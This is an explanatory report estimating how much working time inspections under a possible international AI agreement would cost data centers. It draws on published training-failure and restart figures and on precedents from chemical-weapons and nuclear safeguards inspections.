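# How inspections would disrupt AI training runs and data centers

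## What an inspection could interrupt

Inspecting data centers is a proposed way to check that countries keep an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Most proposals rely on controlling hardware. Governments would limit or license the largest AI projects, and an international inspectorate would send people into data centers to count chips, look for tampering and perhaps install monitoring equipment. No such agreement exists yet. One practical objection is that inspections would take up a lot of data centers' working time. AI data centers run around the clock on expensive equipment that soon goes out of date, and a firm that loses a week may fear falling behind its rivals. The time lost would depend on what the machines are doing when inspectors arrive and which machines the inspectors need to touch.

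### How a cluster trains a model

The most important equipment is the accelerator, a chip specialized for AI computation. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A cluster is a large number of accelerators networked to share a single job. A training run is the job that produces a model. For a large model, it often lasts weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of such runs.

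In each step of a training run, every accelerator processes its share of a batch of data and computes gradients, which are numbers showing how the model's parameters should change to reduce its errors. The accelerators then exchange their gradients, add them up, update the parameters and begin the next step from the same updated model. None of them can continue until the exchange is complete, so if one machine drops out, the rest have to wait.

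Engineers call this synchronous training. When a GPU or server fails during such a run at Meta, every machine in the job goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and all of them have to set up their network connections again (Salpekar, Varma et al., *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). The machines must then redo whatever they had computed since that checkpoint. If failures come at random moments, the repeated work averages half the interval between checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open-source models, reports saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's tests. At that pace, 250 steps would take 83 minutes, and an average crash would lose about 40 minutes of work.

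Restarting takes time as well. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover from each. A 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes in 18, so effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on progress that the run keeps, would be 44%. Meta achieved 95% to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues propose dividing the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each training its own copy of the model on part of the data. A failure then stops one replica while the others continue, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80%. So one stopped machine halts the whole job in ordinary synchronous training, but not necessarily in the newest designs.

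An inspection disrupts a training run less when the operator has advance warning. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through interruptions, separates planned stops, such as scheduled maintenance, from crashes that come without notice. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) describes how a planned stop works at Google. The job receives notice of the coming shutdown, finishes its outstanding work, saves a checkpoint and exits, and no progress is lost. Google built that system for advertising models, but the K2-Horizon team has similar commands for language models, one to stop a run cleanly and another to relaunch it from the latest valid checkpoint. An operator who knows that inspectors will need a machine at two o'clock therefore loses the time a restart takes but has to repeat very little work.

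### Serving users is different

Once a model exists, the operator runs it to answer users' requests, which engineers call serving or inference. A service typically consists of many replicas of the same model, each running on a few to several dozen accelerators and handling its own requests without waiting for the others. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* that when a replica fails, its interrupted requests go back into the queue and new traffic goes to the remaining replicas. The operator loses some capacity for a few minutes but does not risk losing a month of accumulated work.

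The figures come from a working cluster of 918 GPUs at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Over 18 weeks, its replicas restarted 46 times a day on average, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. The restarts took up 2,967 GPU-hours, about 0.1% of the cluster's available time. That figure leaves out the spare machines that operators pay for so that healthy replicas can absorb the extra traffic. It also depends on having spare capacity, because under sustained load the remaining replicas may not keep up and requests get dropped. Taking one rack offline for an inspection at a quiet hour would hardly disrupt such a service, but taking half the building offline on a busy afternoon would.

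Some training runs include both kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, part of the cluster serves the model to generate attempts while another part updates it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection ran this stage for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. The system moved work from failed serving machines to healthy ones, but the job had to restart when a machine doing the updates failed. The choice of machine to inspect can therefore matter more than how long inspectors keep it. Reflection also requires a repaired machine to pass an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours before returning to use, and an operator might well want the same test for a server that inspectors have opened.

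### Three forms of inspection

The word "inspection" covers a visit, an equipment check, and the installation of monitoring.

Inspectors visit a site to compare it with what the country or the operator has declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what they would examine: the chips' identifying numbers, logs of what the chips have done, the site's total computing power, security measures, and records of large training runs. Inspectors could visit periodically, stay at the site permanently, or arrive at short notice because someone suspects a violation (a challenge inspection). Much of this work is reading, counting and asking questions, which inspectors can do while the machines keep running.

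In an equipment check, inspectors examine particular chips or servers to establish that the hardware is the model the operator declared, that nobody has tampered with it, or that its memory holds nothing the operator has concealed. The machine may have to be idle, switched off or open on a bench. The most extreme checks destroy the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level, which they consider not yet feasible, includes destructive testing of hardware samples.

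Installed monitoring equipment stays in place after inspectors leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, discusses network taps, which would intercept the data passing between accelerators, and sensors that would record such things as power use. The inspectorate could compare these measurements with the operator's account of what the cluster did. It could also repeat a sample of the declared computations on a separate, trusted cluster to see whether the results match, a method known as re-execution. These checks are meant to establish that the declared work took place as described and that the known data centers did no other large-scale work. The paper cautions that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

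Visits alone would leave a gap, since a cluster that passes inspection on Thursday could begin a forbidden run on Friday. The hardware governance survey rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. That is presumably why many proposals combine the forms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven, challenge inspections in six, and monitoring devices outside the chip in four.

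### Four kinds of cost

Downtime, when equipment does no useful work, is the disruption people usually have in mind. Its natural unit is the accelerator-hour (one accelerator idle for one hour). Because of synchronous training, far more equipment may stand idle than is being inspected.

Overhead is a lasting loss of speed or capacity while the equipment keeps working, for example because a monitoring device slows the traffic between accelerators. It is easy to overlook because nothing visibly stops, but it accumulates. A 1% slowdown throughout a 100-day run loses as much computing as switching the whole cluster off for a day, so a monitoring device that looks harmless could waste more computing than a long visit.

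Inspections also take staff time. Somebody has to escort the inspectors, find records, answer questions and keep trade secrets out of view. None of this idles an accelerator, but the engineers who know a cluster best may also be the ones who keep its training run going.

Inspections could delay new equipment if chips have to be checked before they enter service. Downtime records would not include this loss, because the chips were never running. Their owner has already paid for them, though, and they lose value while they wait because newer chips keep arriving.

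The disruption caused by inspections is also distinct from the disruption caused by the agreement's own rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities and restrict the scale of training. Under their draft, operators would have to keep hardware switched off where inspectors could not verify its use, so a cluster might stay off for a year. An operator could fairly complain, but mostly about what the agreement forbids, and quicker inspectors would help only if they could verify the work.

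### A four-day visit

Suppose 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, are partway through a synchronous training run when inspectors come for four days. On Monday the inspectors review purchase records and the declared inventory. On Tuesday they walk the aisles and read serial numbers off running machines. On Wednesday they open ten servers, and on Thursday they interview staff and write up their findings.

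Only Wednesday's work interrupts the training run. The operator knows the hour in advance, so engineers save a checkpoint, replace the ten servers under inspection with ten standby servers, and resume. If this takes as long as the 10 minutes Meta needs after a failure, the cluster loses about 16,700 accelerator-hours. Keeping the 80 accelerators in the ten opened servers out of use for a full day adds 1,920. Stopping the whole cluster for four days would have lost 9.6 million accelerator-hours, so the loss from the visit is about 0.2% of that. At one failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would have had about 320 unplanned interruptions during the same four days anyway.

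The example's assumptions favor the inspectors. It assumes that the operator has spare servers and that the inspectors take all ten at once, since ten separate removals would mean ten restarts. Most importantly, it assumes that the rest of the cluster may keep working, which matters much more than the length of the visit. If the inspectorate feared that an operator would move chips or erase evidence overnight, it might halt everything until the visit was over, and four days on site would then mean four days of downtime.

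### No agreement yet

As of early December 2026, no international agreement sends inspectors into AI data centers. The closest development is a channel proposed by the United States and China for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security, reported in September (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Trump-Xi summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Further talks were due in November, but by the middle of that month public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The channel would not require anyone to enter a data center. Under a White House accord, six American companies will hire external auditors by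 December 31, but this pledge is voluntary and has no treaty behind it (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The technology is also unfinished. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data center computations could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. In November, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

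There are no records of AI treaty inspections to show how many hours would be lost, and some proposals do not estimate this. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, cover only technical feasibility and leave commercial friction aside. Any estimate has to combine several sources. The proposals show what inspectors would want to do, and tests of single components give timings for parts of the work. Evidence on whole inspections of working sites, with real inspectors and an operator who wants to keep production going, has to come from other industries, such as chemical manufacturing.

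## How chemical and nuclear plants keep working under inspection

International inspectors have been visiting commercial chemical plants since the late 1990s under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many chemicals that could go into a weapon also have ordinary industrial, agricultural or medical uses. Member countries therefore declare which sites handle such chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. The inspections proposed for data centers are similar, since inspectors would also enter private firms doing legitimate work and look for signs of prohibited activity.

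### Notice and time limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts plants by the danger of the chemicals they handle. Schedule 1 chemicals have a history as weapons and almost no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals could also be used in weapons but have a small commercial market. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, although armies have used them too. A fourth class covers plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, because their equipment might also be able to make toxic ones. The limits below come from the treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes.

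| Class of plant | Minimum notice | Maximum duration | Most inspections per site in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country (72 for a first inspection) | No fixed limit | Depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 |

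The maximum durations exclude the briefings before and after an inspection, and inspectors can stay longer only if the country agrees. The yearly limit on a country's inspections in the last two classes combined is three plus 5% of the sites it has declared in those classes, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year.

The annex requires inspectors to cause the least possible inconvenience and to "avoid unnecessarily hampering or delaying the operation of a facility". They may not operate anything themselves. If they need to see a piece of equipment working, they ask the plant's representative, who must arrange it as far as possible. The word "unnecessarily" allows delays that the inspectors' task requires, so production could still stop. But inspectors must prefer a check that doesn't interrupt production.

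### From the telephone call to the report

When the OPCW gives notice that it will inspect a Schedule 2 plant in Britain, British officials have one hour to acknowledge the notice. They telephone the company immediately, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that may face inspection. A written message follows with the inspectors' names, their arrival time and what the site will have to provide. The company then has about two days to gather its people and papers.

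The inspectors, usually two to four of them, can reach the plant 48 hours after the notice at the earliest. They land at one of a few designated airports, where officials check their passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. The country must help them reach the site within 12 hours of landing. Three British escorts normally stay with them throughout: two civil servants and a technical adviser from the government's defense laboratory at Porton Down.

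At the plant, a company representative briefs the inspectors on what the site does, its layout, the areas the declaration covers and the safety rules. The treaty allows three hours for this briefing, but one is usually enough. A clear briefing can shorten the visit, because the inspectors arrive knowing little about the manufacturing process.

Next, the inspectors often get a quick tour, which American officials call the "windshield" tour. They then propose a plan listing the areas they want to see and the order they want to see them in. The company can ask for changes, for instance because a plant manager is only free on Thursday.

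The inspectors then physically inspect the declared plant, walking through its control room, laboratories, warehouses, workshops and waste treatment area, and perhaps a locked, disused building. They ask staff what happens in each place. The treaty lets them work around the clock, but in British experience they keep to the plant's normal working hours as far as they can.

After the walk comes desk work. For a Schedule 2 plant, the inspectors go through three calendar years of records plus the current year to date. They want what accountants would call a reconciliation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, advice from the US agency that hosts these visits, sets it out as an equation:

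opening inventory + amount produced = transfers + closing inventory

Suppose a plant began the year with 20 tonnes of a chemical, made 100 and shipped 95. It should have 25 tonnes left. If the tanks hold 24, staff have to explain the missing tonne, which might have gone into waste or stayed behind as residue in drums. Inspectors also trace selected batches from the annual total back to the original production sheet. At Schedule 3 plants and those in the fourth class, they spot-check the records instead of doing a full balance.

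Inspectors take samples only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 plants. When they do, two more inspectors usually join the team. A plant employee draws the sample while they watch, and the company may keep a duplicate. The analysis takes place on site where possible, in about 20 square meters of laboratory space with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard. The instruments may need to stay on overnight. If a sample has to be analyzed off site, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must test it.

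After an inspection, the inspectors have up to 24 hours to write their preliminary findings. Company staff and the escorts read the draft, correct mistakes and point out anything commercially sensitive. Before the team leaves, the escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without permission. The final report usually arrives within about two weeks.

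If every stage takes as long as the rules allow, the sequence lasts 171 hours, or about a week: 48 hours of notice, 3 of briefing, 96 of inspection and 24 of report writing. The company hosts inspectors for 123 of those hours. The total for a Schedule 3 plant is also 171 hours, but 120 of them are notice, and the company hosts inspectors for only 51.

### What keeps running and who stops work

This routine does not require the production line to stop. The annex lists what inspectors may examine at a Schedule 2 plant, and the entry for reaction vessels covers only their "external aspect". While the vessel is running, inspectors can follow the feed pipes, look at the control equipment and see where the product goes.

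An inspection takes up the time of the plant's staff, who have to brief and escort the inspectors, unlock doors and explain what each area is for. The UK government wants these to be people who know the areas well, such as plant and laboratory managers, who are the employees a plant would least like to spare. Record keepers have to produce records of sales, purchases, stock counts and waste transfers on request. The company also has to provide a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it, and the government asks the company to provide lunch so that the inspectors can stay on site and finish sooner.

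Companies do much of the work before the inspectors arrive. The UK government advises each company to appoint a liaison officer, check its own declaration and prepare the briefing well in advance. Its checklists include site maps, organization charts, lists of every chemical on the premises, production and sales records, safety assessments, proof of who owns the site, and the plant's downtime and maintenance records.

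American advice puts more weight on protecting secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* tells companies to identify their confidential information in advance, because the government will protect only what they have identified. Plants can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, black out unrelated parts of documents and plan a tour route that avoids certain areas. If a company wants help, a government team will come before the inspectors arrive. A company can also refuse consent, and officials then seek a warrant.

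The UK government warns that a plant which routinely uses these protections to hide things will arouse suspicion and attract more questions. Plants may even need to explain ordinary safety features. Armed guards, emergency shelters and sealed control rooms could be signs of weapons work, though American plants often have them for innocent reasons. A plant that can't produce adequate records risks a finding of "uncertainty", and every member country would then learn that inspectors could not confirm compliance. In Britain, it could also lead to prosecution. Good preparation takes staff time but lowers the risk of a much longer argument later.

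Most of the evidence that production continues comes from governments, which have a reason to sound reassuring because they want companies to cooperate. Better evidence would come from the companies. Within 90 days of an inspection, American plants must report its costs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, including staff time, legal fees and "impacts on production (if any)". The words "if any" suggest that officials don't expect production losses every time. A published tally of these reports would show how often losses occur and how large they are.

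### What industry expected in 1993

American companies had to consider these costs before any real inspection had taken place. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, examined the likely effects on industry in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Some of the report's evidence came from mock inspections. Countries had held more than 200 by then, including five in the United States.

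The first American trial inspection took place in February 1989 at a plant in West Virginia that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The company reported that preparation took 100 hours of staff time and cost $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that the figure would hold for a real inspection with foreign inspectors and different procedures.

The high estimate came from the Department of Defense, which put the cost at $200,000 to $500,000 for a large, complex site doing highly secret work, such as making advanced materials for stealth aircraft. Most of that was for preparation, which meant training escorts, covering equipment and rehearsing the inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment gave reasons to think the estimate was too high. Some purchases, such as equipment covers, are made only once, the estimate probably assumed too many staff, and plants would get better at hosting inspections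 with practice.

Neither estimate was mainly about lost production. The office expected inspections to interfere with production only rarely, since inspectors had to follow the treaty's rule and plants could refuse an unreasonable request if they offered another way to settle the question. A plant could also agree with the OPCW in advance to rule out sampling at points where it would disrupt the line. The costliest stoppages the office foresaw were ones companies might choose themselves. A firm might shut down part of a plant during the visit for safety or to hide a trade secret, or move a process elsewhere for good. The office thought these stoppages would be quite rare too.

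The industry worried most about trade secrets. The inspection teams would include people from competing countries, who might learn how an American firm made its products. The office took the risk seriously but thought inspections might increase it only slightly, because industrial spies already had many other ways to get information. The drug industry later opposed inspections for biological weapons out of the same fear.

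The study's discussion of compensation reflects that priority by dealing with stolen secrets rather than idle equipment. A company could not sue the OPCW, which has legal immunity. It might sue an individual inspector if the organization's director-general waived that person's immunity, but it would struggle to prove the theft and the inspector might be unable to pay. A claim against the US government would face legal obstacles unless Congress agreed to accept liability. Some analysts instead proposed a simple claims procedure with a moderate standard of proof, since a strict standard would prevent companies from being compensated and a loose one would make the government pay for secrets lost in other ways. Other options were an international fund paid for by member countries and an insurance scheme run by the industry. No government fund covered the expense of preparing for inspections,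 so companies would have to pay for it themselves.

The office also asked whether instruments could replace some of the visits. Flow meters and other sensors could record what entered and left a reaction vessel and alert The Hague if something looked wrong. Most of the industry hated the idea. A sensor might pick up traces of a secret catalyst, and inspectors would have to learn more about a process to install the equipment than they would on an ordinary visit. The instruments also needed regular calibration and protection against tampering, and a cheat could run a new pipe around them. An expert at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the office that instruments good enough to be useful would be "horrendously expensive and more intrusive than inspections".

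A more modest device from the University of Hamburg took tiny samples from the production line at random times and stored them on a cassette tape, up to 1,200 in a year, for inspectors to analyze at their next visit. The office concluded that limited use of such systems could make visits fewer and less intrusive but could not replace them.

### What happened afterwards

Inspections turned out to be smaller and rarer than the office had planned for. It expected teams of 6 to 10 people, but teams in Britain usually have two to four. It thought the OPCW might have enough staff to inspect up to a few thousand sites a year, only some of them in private industry. The budget that OPCW member countries adopted provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The Indian delegation to the OPCW says in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that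 the higher figure restores the level from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Even so, 241 visits a year would reach fewer than 1% of the 25,000 plants that the office expected to be open to inspection worldwide.

The office did better on timing. It predicted that industry would not feel the full effect for about a decade, because inspectors would at first be busy overseeing the destruction of existing weapons. Figures from India's National Authority for the CWC, in *Verification*, fit this prediction well. India had at most 6 industry inspections a year until 2005, then 12 in 2006 and 27 in 2013. The total reached 393 by the end of November 2024. About 71% of these were at Schedule 3 plants or in the fourth class, where an inspection can last at most 24 hours. In 2014 India had 20 inspections in those two classes, the most the treaty allows in a year.

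Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and a Schedule 2 plant there can expect one every three or four years. Even if each lasted the full 96 hours, inspectors would be in the plant less than 0.4% of the time, and production could continue during their visit. Challenge inspections would be more disruptive, because they may last 84 hours and involve a larger team working day and night. But the UK government reports that no country has ever requested one, so the evidence for low disruption comes entirely from routine, cooperative visits.

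These numbers mainly show that chemical plants are seldom inspected, partly because the OPCW has a limited budget. They reveal little about how much a single inspection disrupts a plant. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer large clusters to cover than there are chemical plants, and several proposals would have it visit them often or keep inspectors there permanently. Cluster operators could then have to set aside hours for inspections every week, rather than every few years as chemical companies do.

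### Nuclear plants that do stop

Unlike chemical plants, some nuclear plants halt production for a check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, under a system called safeguards. Most safeguards agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model text the agency published in 1972. Its rule on disruption, which is close to the chemical one, is that safeguards should avoid "undue interference" in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in the operation of facilities. Inspectors may not operate a facility themselves and must ask for any operation they need carried out.

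The reason that some plants stop anyway is the material. A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium powder into pellets and loads the pellets into metal rods. At any moment some of the uranium is in hoppers, furnaces, filters and scrap bins. Inspectors want to know whether any has gone missing, so they compare what the books predict with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − measured closing inventory

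This is nearly the same calculation that chemical inspectors do, except that the last term must be an actual measurement of everything in the plant, because a small fraction of a large stock could matter for a weapon. Powder moving through a line is hard to weigh, so operators tend to halt the line about once a year, clear as much uranium as they can out of the equipment, and put it into containers for staff to weigh and inspectors to check. How long the line stops depends on the plant and on how much material clings to the machinery. Each week of downtime reduces the year's production by about 2%. Inspections don't cause all of that loss, since a plant also needs an accurate stock count for its own accounts and can do maintenance while the line is empty.

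Inspections disrupt power reactors less. Their fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count and identify by serial number, but during operation the assemblies are inside a closed vessel. Most reactors have to shut down every one to two years to replace some of their fuel, and inspectors check the core then. The reactor would have been off anyway, so the inspection causes little or no loss of electricity as long as it doesn't prolong the shutdown.

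Between those visits, seals show whether anyone has opened the reactor vessel, and cameras watch the places where spent fuel could leave. Inspectors can review months of recordings in one visit instead of coming every week. Some reactors, including Canada's CANDU design, refuel while running, so inspectors have no convenient time to look inside. At these reactors, unattended counters can register each fuel bundle as it comes out. Chemical plants are much harder to watch than reactors, although the Office of Technology Assessment cited the IAEA's video recorders as a precedent for them. Reactor fuel moves rarely and in large, countable pieces, whereas a chemical plant may make several products and change its piping fairly often.

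The chemical treaty allows permanent instruments at Schedule 1 facilities. These can save visits, but the treaty also allows extra visits to maintain them. Plant staff must report anything that might affect the equipment, and inspectors test it each time they come.

### What a data center could copy

Whether a plant has to stop for an inspection seems to depend mostly on where the evidence is. At a chemical plant, inspectors can find most of what they need in the records, on the outside of the equipment or in a small sample. At a nuclear fuel plant, the evidence is inside the machinery, in a form that nobody can measure while it is moving.

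Much of a data center inspection resembles a chemical plant inspection, since inspectors can do the reading, counting and interviewing during a training run. The rule against inspectors operating equipment would also carry over well. If they wanted to see a command run on a server, the operator's engineers could type it, just as chemical plant workers draw the samples. This would reduce the risk that an inspector's mistake crashes a job running on thousands of machines.

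The notice periods would be more than long enough to avoid lost work, since engineers can save a checkpoint and stop a run cleanly in minutes. But an operator could also use the 48 hours to destroy evidence. Making a chemical weapon can leave traces in the production line, the waste and even the walls and floor, and cleaning them away takes effort and may fail. Computer memory can be overwritten in moments without leaving physical traces. An inspectorate might therefore want much shorter notice than chemical inspectors give, or monitoring equipment that is already in place when the notice goes out. Shorter notice would leave the operator less time to prepare spare machines and free up the right staff.

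Data centers would find it hard to copy a chemical plant's accounting, because used accelerator-hours leave no closing inventory for inspectors to examine. In principle, an operator could report how many accelerator-hours went to training, serving users, repairs and standing idle. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 72 million of these hours in a 30-day month. But inspectors would have only the operator's word and whatever logs or saved models the work left behind. This is one reason so many proposals add network taps or the re-execution of past work to inspection visits.

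Timing inspections to coincide with planned stops, as at reactors, is probably the most useful idea for a long training run. Inspectors could open servers between runs or during maintenance, and examine machines that have already failed. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 80 failures a day, and inspecting the broken machines before they return to service would barely slow the run. But an operator with something to hide could keep incriminating machines out of the repair queue, so inspectors would still need to choose some machines at random. Clusters also have no equivalent of a reactor's unavoidable refueling stop, so inspectors who always waited for a convenient pause might arrive after a forbidden run had finished.

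Chemical inspections are the least useful precedent for checks that need the machine itself, such as examining a chip on a bench or proving what its memory holds. A worker can take a sample from a chemical line while it runs, but a server has to leave the training run to be examined on a bench. The annual stocktaking at a nuclear fuel plant is a closer comparison because production stops for it. The operator knows roughly when the stop will come, plans maintenance around it and counts the lost production as a cost of running the plant.

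## Pausing a months-long training run

AI companies already stop training runs for maintenance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers a 54-day period in the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which used about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Meta planned 47 of those stops, for instance to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected.

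Hardware problems, confirmed or suspected, caused about 78% of the unexpected stops. Meta attributed 148 stops to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory failures, 54 to software bugs, 35 to network switches or cables, and 32 to unplanned maintenance on individual servers. The paper attributes 58.7% of the total to GPU problems of all kinds, but its counts of these problems add up to 64%.

Meta still achieved an effective training time above 90%, so the run lost less than 5.4 of its 54 days. That averages less than 17 minutes for each of the 466 stops, including any work the machines had to repeat. Software handled nearly all the stops, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

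Automated maintenance interrupted Meta's run at least once a day. New training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and driver updates, according to *TrainMover*. The run was interrupted 466 times in eight weeks, so a 15-minute pause for an inspection would probably not have stood out. But Meta's stops were short, so they are good evidence of how much stopping and restarting disrupts a run, but not of what happens when 16,000 GPUs sit idle for days.

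### Newer and larger runs

*Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training clusters, cites Meta's figures along with a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. These numbers are hard to compare because the clusters differ in size and the firms may count failures differently.

Failures per server are a fairer measure. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent rate of unexpected interruptions for Llama 3 was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. The later job's rate was about 40% lower, and its effective training time was higher even though it used twice as many GPUs. This was partly because Meta got better at finding and removing malfunctioning GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits used to be the most common cause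 of interruptions and now account for 7.4% of them.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports similar results from a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, which had an effective training time of up to 97%. The run had 175 incidents, about two a day, including 20 restarts that engineers chose to make to change code or data. They made 31 such restarts in a one-month run of another model. Better code made the longer run 25% more efficient than at its start, and the shorter one 58%. These gains far outweighed the minutes lost to each restart.

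| Training run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 16,000 | 2.8 hours | Over 90% |
| Later job (Meta) | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Three-month run (ByteDance) | 9,600 | 12 hours | Up to 97% |

There is less evidence for clusters of 100,000 GPUs. A talk on Llama 4 at @Scale, a Meta engineering conference, described slower start-ups and more frequent failures at that size. The estimate of one failure every 18 minutes comes from Salpekar and colleagues, but scaling up their own rate for 32,000 GPUs gives about 29 failures a day at 100,000, or one every 50 minutes. If each recovery took 10 minutes, effective training time would then be 80% rather than 44%, even in ordinary synchronous training.

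The 18-minute figure is still plausible. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, covers only the links between servers and network switches. Even if each link failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

How much one visit matters also depends on how long the run is. The research group Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models that training time has grown about 40% a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, which the trend would reach in about 2027. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a firm planning a longer run would do better to wait and start later with better ones. Some smaller projects also have long runs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 and 49 days for two small language models and an estimated 215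 days for a larger one.

A four-day stop would take 4.4% of a 90-day run but only 1.5% of a nine-month run, though the longer run would probably be inspected more times.

### What a planned stop costs

Operators begin a planned stop by saving the run's state in a checkpoint. They normally save checkpoints while training continues, so each one delays the machines very little. On 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues measured a pause of 13 seconds per checkpoint with a standard method and 0.02 seconds with their own.

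The last checkpoint before an inspection needs more care, because it has to survive whatever the inspectors do. A copy in a server's working memory disappears when someone switches the server off, so the operator has to wait until the checkpoint is on disk, preferably outside the machines under inspection. Storing it at another site also protects against a site-wide outage, which could otherwise destroy the model and force the firm to start over. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes a roundtable of data center operators at which this was one concern.

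Faster disks may not shorten the time it takes to save and reload a training run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a cluster of 504 GPUs where saving used only 16% of the storage system's maximum write speed and loading used 21.5% of its maximum read speed, because requests were queuing up before they reached the disks.

While the run is paused, the machines sit idle for as long as the inspection requires. They use less electricity, but the owner still pays for the chips and the building.

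The restart has several parts, which Salpekar and colleagues timed:

- **Finding machines.** This can take up to five minutes if the job gives up all its GPUs and requests them again. Keeping a few standby machines ready makes it much shorter.
- **Reconnecting the network.** This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- **Loading the checkpoint.** This and other start-up work, such as health checks, don't take much longer on a larger cluster.
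- **Running the first step.** It can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and fetch data.

Some of these parts can't overlap. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, explains that the machines can load the checkpoint only after the network is working again. It also cites a case in which reconnecting just 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds, so good software can matter more than cluster size.

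A job also restarts faster if it keeps the same machines. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance needed 768 seconds to restart a job when it requested all the machines again, but only 65 seconds when it left them in place. Inspectors who leave the cluster as they found it therefore save the operator about 12 minutes.

Finally, the operator tests the machines that inspectors have handled. Reflection's acceptance test takes 2 to 2.5 hours, which would not delay the run if standby machines did the work in the meantime. If the whole cluster had been stopped, the run could not resume until the test was finished.

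The total is a simple sum:

lost time = length of the stop + saving time + restart time

Restart time includes any testing that holds up the run. If the stop comes without notice, the operator also loses, on average, half a checkpoint interval of work. Meta saves a lasting checkpoint every 100 steps, about every 33 minutes, so a surprise stop would lose about 17 minutes of work. ByteDance's system can save after every step, which reduces this loss to seconds. Half an hour's notice would have the same effect at Meta, since the operator could wait for the next checkpoint before stopping.

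To turn lost time into money, multiply it by the number of idle accelerators and the hourly price of one:

cost = lost time × idle accelerators × price per accelerator-hour

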